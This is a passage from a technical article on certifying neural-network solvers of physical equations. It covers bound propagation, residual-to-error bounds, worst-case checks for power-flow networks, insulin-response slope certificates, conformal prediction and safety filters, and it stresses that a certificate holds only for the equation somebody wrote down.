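The limits on the starting state and edges come from an older technique called CROWN. A network alternates weighted sums with a curved function such as tanh. If the input to a tanh lies between two known values, one straight line can stay above the curve over that range and another below it. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, gives

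A₁·x + a₁ ≤ û(x) ≤ A₂·x + a₂

for every input x = (t, z) in a rectangular region. A linear function is largest and smallest at the corners of the region, so the limits follow immediately.

The residual also contains derivatives, in which each tanh(y) contributes a factor of 1 − tanh²y. The method therefore bounds that curve above and below with lines too, and repeats the procedure for second derivatives. It reuses the bounds already found for each layer, so the computation grows linearly with the number of layers rather than quadratically.

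Burgers' equation also contains a product, u ∂u/∂z. If p is at least p₁ and q is at least q₁, then (p − p₁)(q − q₁) can't be negative, which gives

pq ≥ p₁q + q₁p − p₁q₁

Similar inequalities limit the product from above.

Together these steps give a correct limit on the residual, but usually a very loose one. For example, t − t² ranges from 0 to 0.25 when t is between 0 and 1, but bounding t and t² separately gives −1 to 1. Splitting the interval in half narrows this to −0.5 to 0.75, and splitting it into a thousand pieces gives −0.001 to 0.251. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) proves that its computed limits likewise converge to the true size of the residual.

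Eiras and colleagues therefore split the region repeatedly, each time choosing the piece where the certified limit was furthest from the values found by sampling. They used two million splits for each residual. These are the results for the squared residual:

| Equation | Largest in 10,000 samples | Largest in 1,000,000 samples | Certified limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 3 days |
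| Schrödinger | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen-Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion-sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The times are for a laptop processor. Training the first three networks had taken less than half an hour each.

The last row, for a model of pollutants spreading through groundwater, is the best argument for certificates. The network looked excellent on ten thousand random samples, but a million samples revealed a huge residual. However, a bad certificate doesn't always mean the solution is inaccurate, since the Allen-Cahn network had an average solution error of only 0.008 despite its large residual. Eiras and colleagues found that residual and solution error were correlated on Burgers' equation, but their method doesn't formally link the two.

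### Larger networks and faster hardware

Splitting a region suits graphics cards because they can bound many pieces in parallel. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a descendant of CROWN processes tens of thousands of pieces at once. *TorchLean* (2026) sets up residual certificates in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but its demonstrations with second derivatives cover only low-dimensional problems.

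The largest certified network is a weather model with 572.5 million weights. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) bounds the model's six-hour temperature forecast for California on one afternoon in July 2023. The highest forecast at any grid point was 47.19 °C, and the certified limit for the whole state, including between grid points, was 47.24 °C. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one graphics card.

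This is impressive for a network of that size, but the limit applies to the forecast, not to the weather, and covers only a single starting state. If the starting state can vary, as it does with measurement error, the limits widen exponentially with the number of layers, so Hsiang and colleagues didn't try to calculate them for the weather model. They also couldn't certify the model's residual, because that requires a known equation in closed form. Their calculations don't yet account for rounding errors.

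Researchers have certified residuals on smaller problems in under ten minutes per problem. They also certified a 25-step rollout for a chaotic equation. The residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11. The certified bounds stayed close together throughout, so the jump was a failure of the network, not an effect of loose bounds.

### From a small residual to a small error

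The formula given earlier for long rollouts also limits a PINN's error. Here ε is the largest residual, and L is the most by which f, in the equation dx/dt = f(x), can magnify a difference between two states. If E is the distance between the prediction and the true state, then

dE/dt ≤ L·E + ε

because the existing error grows at a rate of at most L·E and the residual adds at most ε. If the starting state is exact, the error at time T is at most

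(ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

*Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) applies this bound to PINNs and adds a term for errors in the starting state. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the bound is 0.15 at T = 5 and 22 at T = 10. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 at T = 10 would require a residual below 5 × 10⁻⁷. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) describes the bound as practically useless except over very short times. Hillebrecht and Unger add that an estimate of L from too few points can be too small, which invalidates the guarantee.

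The bound assumes that errors always grow as fast as possible, but in a damped system they die out. For linear equations, Hillebrecht and Unger replace L with the rate at which differences between states grow or shrink. For the mass on a spring with friction 0.1, that rate is −0.05, and the error can never exceed about 21ε. A residual of 0.001 therefore guarantees an error below 0.021 however long the prediction runs, whereas the general formula gives a bound of 35 at T = 10. Long predictions are hardest to certify when the system amplifies small differences or when the bound ignores the system's damping.

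Problems that don't involve time have their own error formulas. One example is Poisson's equation, which can describe the steady temperature of a heated plate. On a square with sides of length 1, the error is at most the largest error at the edges plus an eighth of the largest residual. Mukherjee and colleagues certified a residual of 0.032 and an edge error of 0.00002, which gives an error bound of 0.0040. In the table below, the first four results are theirs and the last is from Hsiang and colleagues. The papers use different error measures, so figures are roughly comparable only within a row.

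| Equation | Certified limit on the error | Error against a reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
| Allen-Cahn | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Wave, one dimension | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.23 | 0.0012 |
| Helmholtz, near resonance | 18 | 0.0007 |

The first three error limits are tight enough to use. The Van der Pol oscillator gains energy in small swings and loses it in large ones. At one time unit, its limit is almost 200 times the measured error, even after Mukherjee and colleagues tightened it by dividing the time into short intervals. Near resonance, a small disturbance can have a very large effect, so the formula for the Helmholtz equation gives a large limit even though the network was accurate.

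*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) avoids this formula by bounding the true solution between two curves. For the equation du/dt = f(t, u), the method trains one network to start at or below the true starting value and satisfy du/dt ≤ f(t, u), and another to start at or above it and satisfy du/dt ≥ f(t, u). It checks both inequalities with interval arithmetic and splits any time interval where the check is inconclusive. The gap between the curves is the certified error. The method is for equations with a single unknown, so it doesn't cover the mass on a spring, which needs both position and velocity.

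A controller may need only a guarantee of stability, which can be easier to prove than accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, shows that a one-sided bound on the residual is enough to certify a learned Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that must fall along every path. Suppose the network is trained to satisfy dV/dt = −w(x), where w is positive everywhere except at rest. The trained network gives dV/dt = −w(x) + r(x), where r is the residual. If a certificate proves that r is smaller than w away from rest, then V always falls there, even if V is a poor solution of the equation.

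### Worst cases in power grids

Grid operators solve optimal power flow problems to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading lines. A neural network can estimate these settings much faster, but its worst error matters more than its average error because an overloaded line can cause a blackout.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, found the worst case by turning the network into an optimisation problem. In a network made of straight-line pieces, each neuron outputs its input s if s is positive and zero otherwise. If s lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the neuron's output y satisfies

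y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  y ≤ s − l(1 − b),  y ≤ h·b

where b is a switch that is either 0 or 1. With b = 1 these conditions force y = s, and with b = 0 they force y = 0. An optimiser can then search every input and every switch setting for the largest violation of a grid limit. The number of switch settings doubles with each neuron, which makes large networks expensive to check.

On grids with up to 300 nodes, the guaranteed worst case was up to ten times larger than the worst case found by conventional sampling. It occurred at the boundaries of the training range, and Venzke and colleagues reduced it by training on a wider range of inputs than they planned to use. This is an easy precaution for any model whose operating range is known.

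Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added a physics loss and got smaller worst-case violations than with ordinary networks. This is better evidence for physics losses than a lower average violation would be, but it comes from DC power flow, which simplifies the grid's equations to linear ones. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) addresses the harder AC equations that real grids follow.

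### Glucose models that obey physiology

The most important rule for a glucose forecaster is that extra insulin must not raise the predicted glucose. Zhang and colleagues tested this on individual cases, but a certificate has to cover every dose in a range. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) credits Kushner and colleagues with a method for verifying that a deep network has correctly learned the effect of insulin.

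The idea is to bound the slope of the forecast with respect to insulin. Suppose a tiny network forecasts

Ĝ = 150 − 20 tanh(i) + 5 tanh(2i)

where i is the insulin dose, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its slope is −20(1 − tanh²i) + 10(1 − tanh²2i). Bounding the two terms separately over the whole range gives a slope of at most 1.6, which proves nothing. Splitting the range in half gives at most −5.7 for the lower doses and −4.2 for the higher ones, so more insulin always lowers this forecast.

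Real networks often fail such tests. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) cites Kushner's finding that deep networks could easily make predictions that would be fatal for a patient. It also describes a network, trained on real driving data, that predicted a parked car would start to move with no throttle.

One method keeps the network's predictions close to those of a trusted reference model, such as a simulator of the human body. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, samples the reference model's outputs in each cell, and clips the network's prediction to the sampled range. The clipped prediction differs from the reference by at most the size of the cell times the reference model's sensitivity to its inputs. This bound holds even if the sampling misses the extremes, because a continuous model takes every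 value between those sampled. But the sensitivity must be known, and a range that is too narrow can clip a correct prediction. In tests on a car, drones and an artificial pancreas, the method reduced violations by orders of magnitude compared with penalty-based training.

However, a network can stay close to a reference and still get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose the reference forecasts a glucose level of 120 for one dose and 110 for a larger one, and the network's forecasts may differ from these by up to 15. The network could then forecast 106 for the smaller dose and 124 for the larger, and a dosing controller using those forecasts would calculate that a larger dose raises glucose. Engineers who need the direction to be right should certify the slope of the forecast with respect to dose.

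### Uncertainty estimates

When no certificate is available, a model can output a range instead of a single number. A common method is to train several networks from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions as the range. The spread can reveal inputs unlike the training data, but not an error that all the networks share.

In the earlier friction example, ten measurements and a penalty towards the wrong value of 0.05 gave estimates that averaged 0.075, with a scatter of 0.0032. A range of twice that scatter on either side of the average runs from about 0.069 to 0.081, far below the true friction of 0.10. As with the heart-cell models, the range leaves out the error in the equation itself.

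Conformal prediction bases its range on the model's past errors and doesn't require the equation to be right. An engineer might measure the size of the errors on 99 held-out cases and use the 95th smallest as the margin. For a new case from the same conditions, the true value then has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within that margin of the prediction, however bad the model is.

That figure is an average over all cases. If 90 per cent of glucose forecasts are easy and always fall within the margin, the method could miss half of the rest and still reach 95 per cent. The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change, for example when a car trained on dry roads meets ice. Hillebrecht and Unger note that statistical error estimates depend on sufficiently rich training data and can't serve as rigorous bounds.

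### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action that a controller proposes and changes it if the model predicts danger. Let h(x) be positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. A common design allows an action a only if

∇h·f̂(x, a) ≥ −k·h(x) + η|∇h|

where f̂ is the learned rate of change, ∇h is the list of slopes of h, k is a positive number that sets how quickly the system may approach the edge, and η is the largest error in f̂. If no error exceeds η, then h falls no faster than k·h, so it never drops below zero. When the proposed action fails the test, the filter substitutes the nearest one that passes.

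The guarantee holds only if every state has a permitted action and η is correct. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its model, trained on dry roads, predicts braking at 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 25 metres. If an engineer allows for a 10 per cent error in the predicted braking, the filter intervenes 27.8 metres from the obstacle. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second even though the filter worked as designed.

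A verifier can check the filter's inequality over a whole region of states, but only for an assumed value of η. Finding η requires measurements from the conditions in which the filter must work.

### Certified against the equation, not the world

Every certificate depends on the equation or rule that somebody wrote down. Suppose an engineer sets the spring's friction to 0.05 when it is really 0.10, then certifies that the network's error is below 0.001. At t = 20 the network predicts swings of height 0.61, while the real height is 0.37. The certificate is still correct, because it bounds the network's error relative to the solution of the engineer's equation, and the network would also pass the coefficient audit.

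The engineer could include the equation's error in the bound. The wrong friction adds as much as about 0.05 to the residual, which raises the guaranteed limit from 0.021 to about 1.1, more than the height from which the mass was released. That limit is valid but too large to be useful, and calculating it requires knowing how wrong the friction might be. Only measurements can show that, and only for the conditions in which they were taken.

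Regulators concentrate on those conditions. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate, quantify how well it generalises, and verify that it is stable across those conditions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's rule for software that automatically sets insulin doses requires clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use, and a study of whether people can use the device safely. Neither document requires a physics-informed model. A certificate could help an aircraft maker demonstrate stability, but it couldn't replace the clinical data, because a proof about a glucose equation doesn't show that the equation describes a patient accurately.
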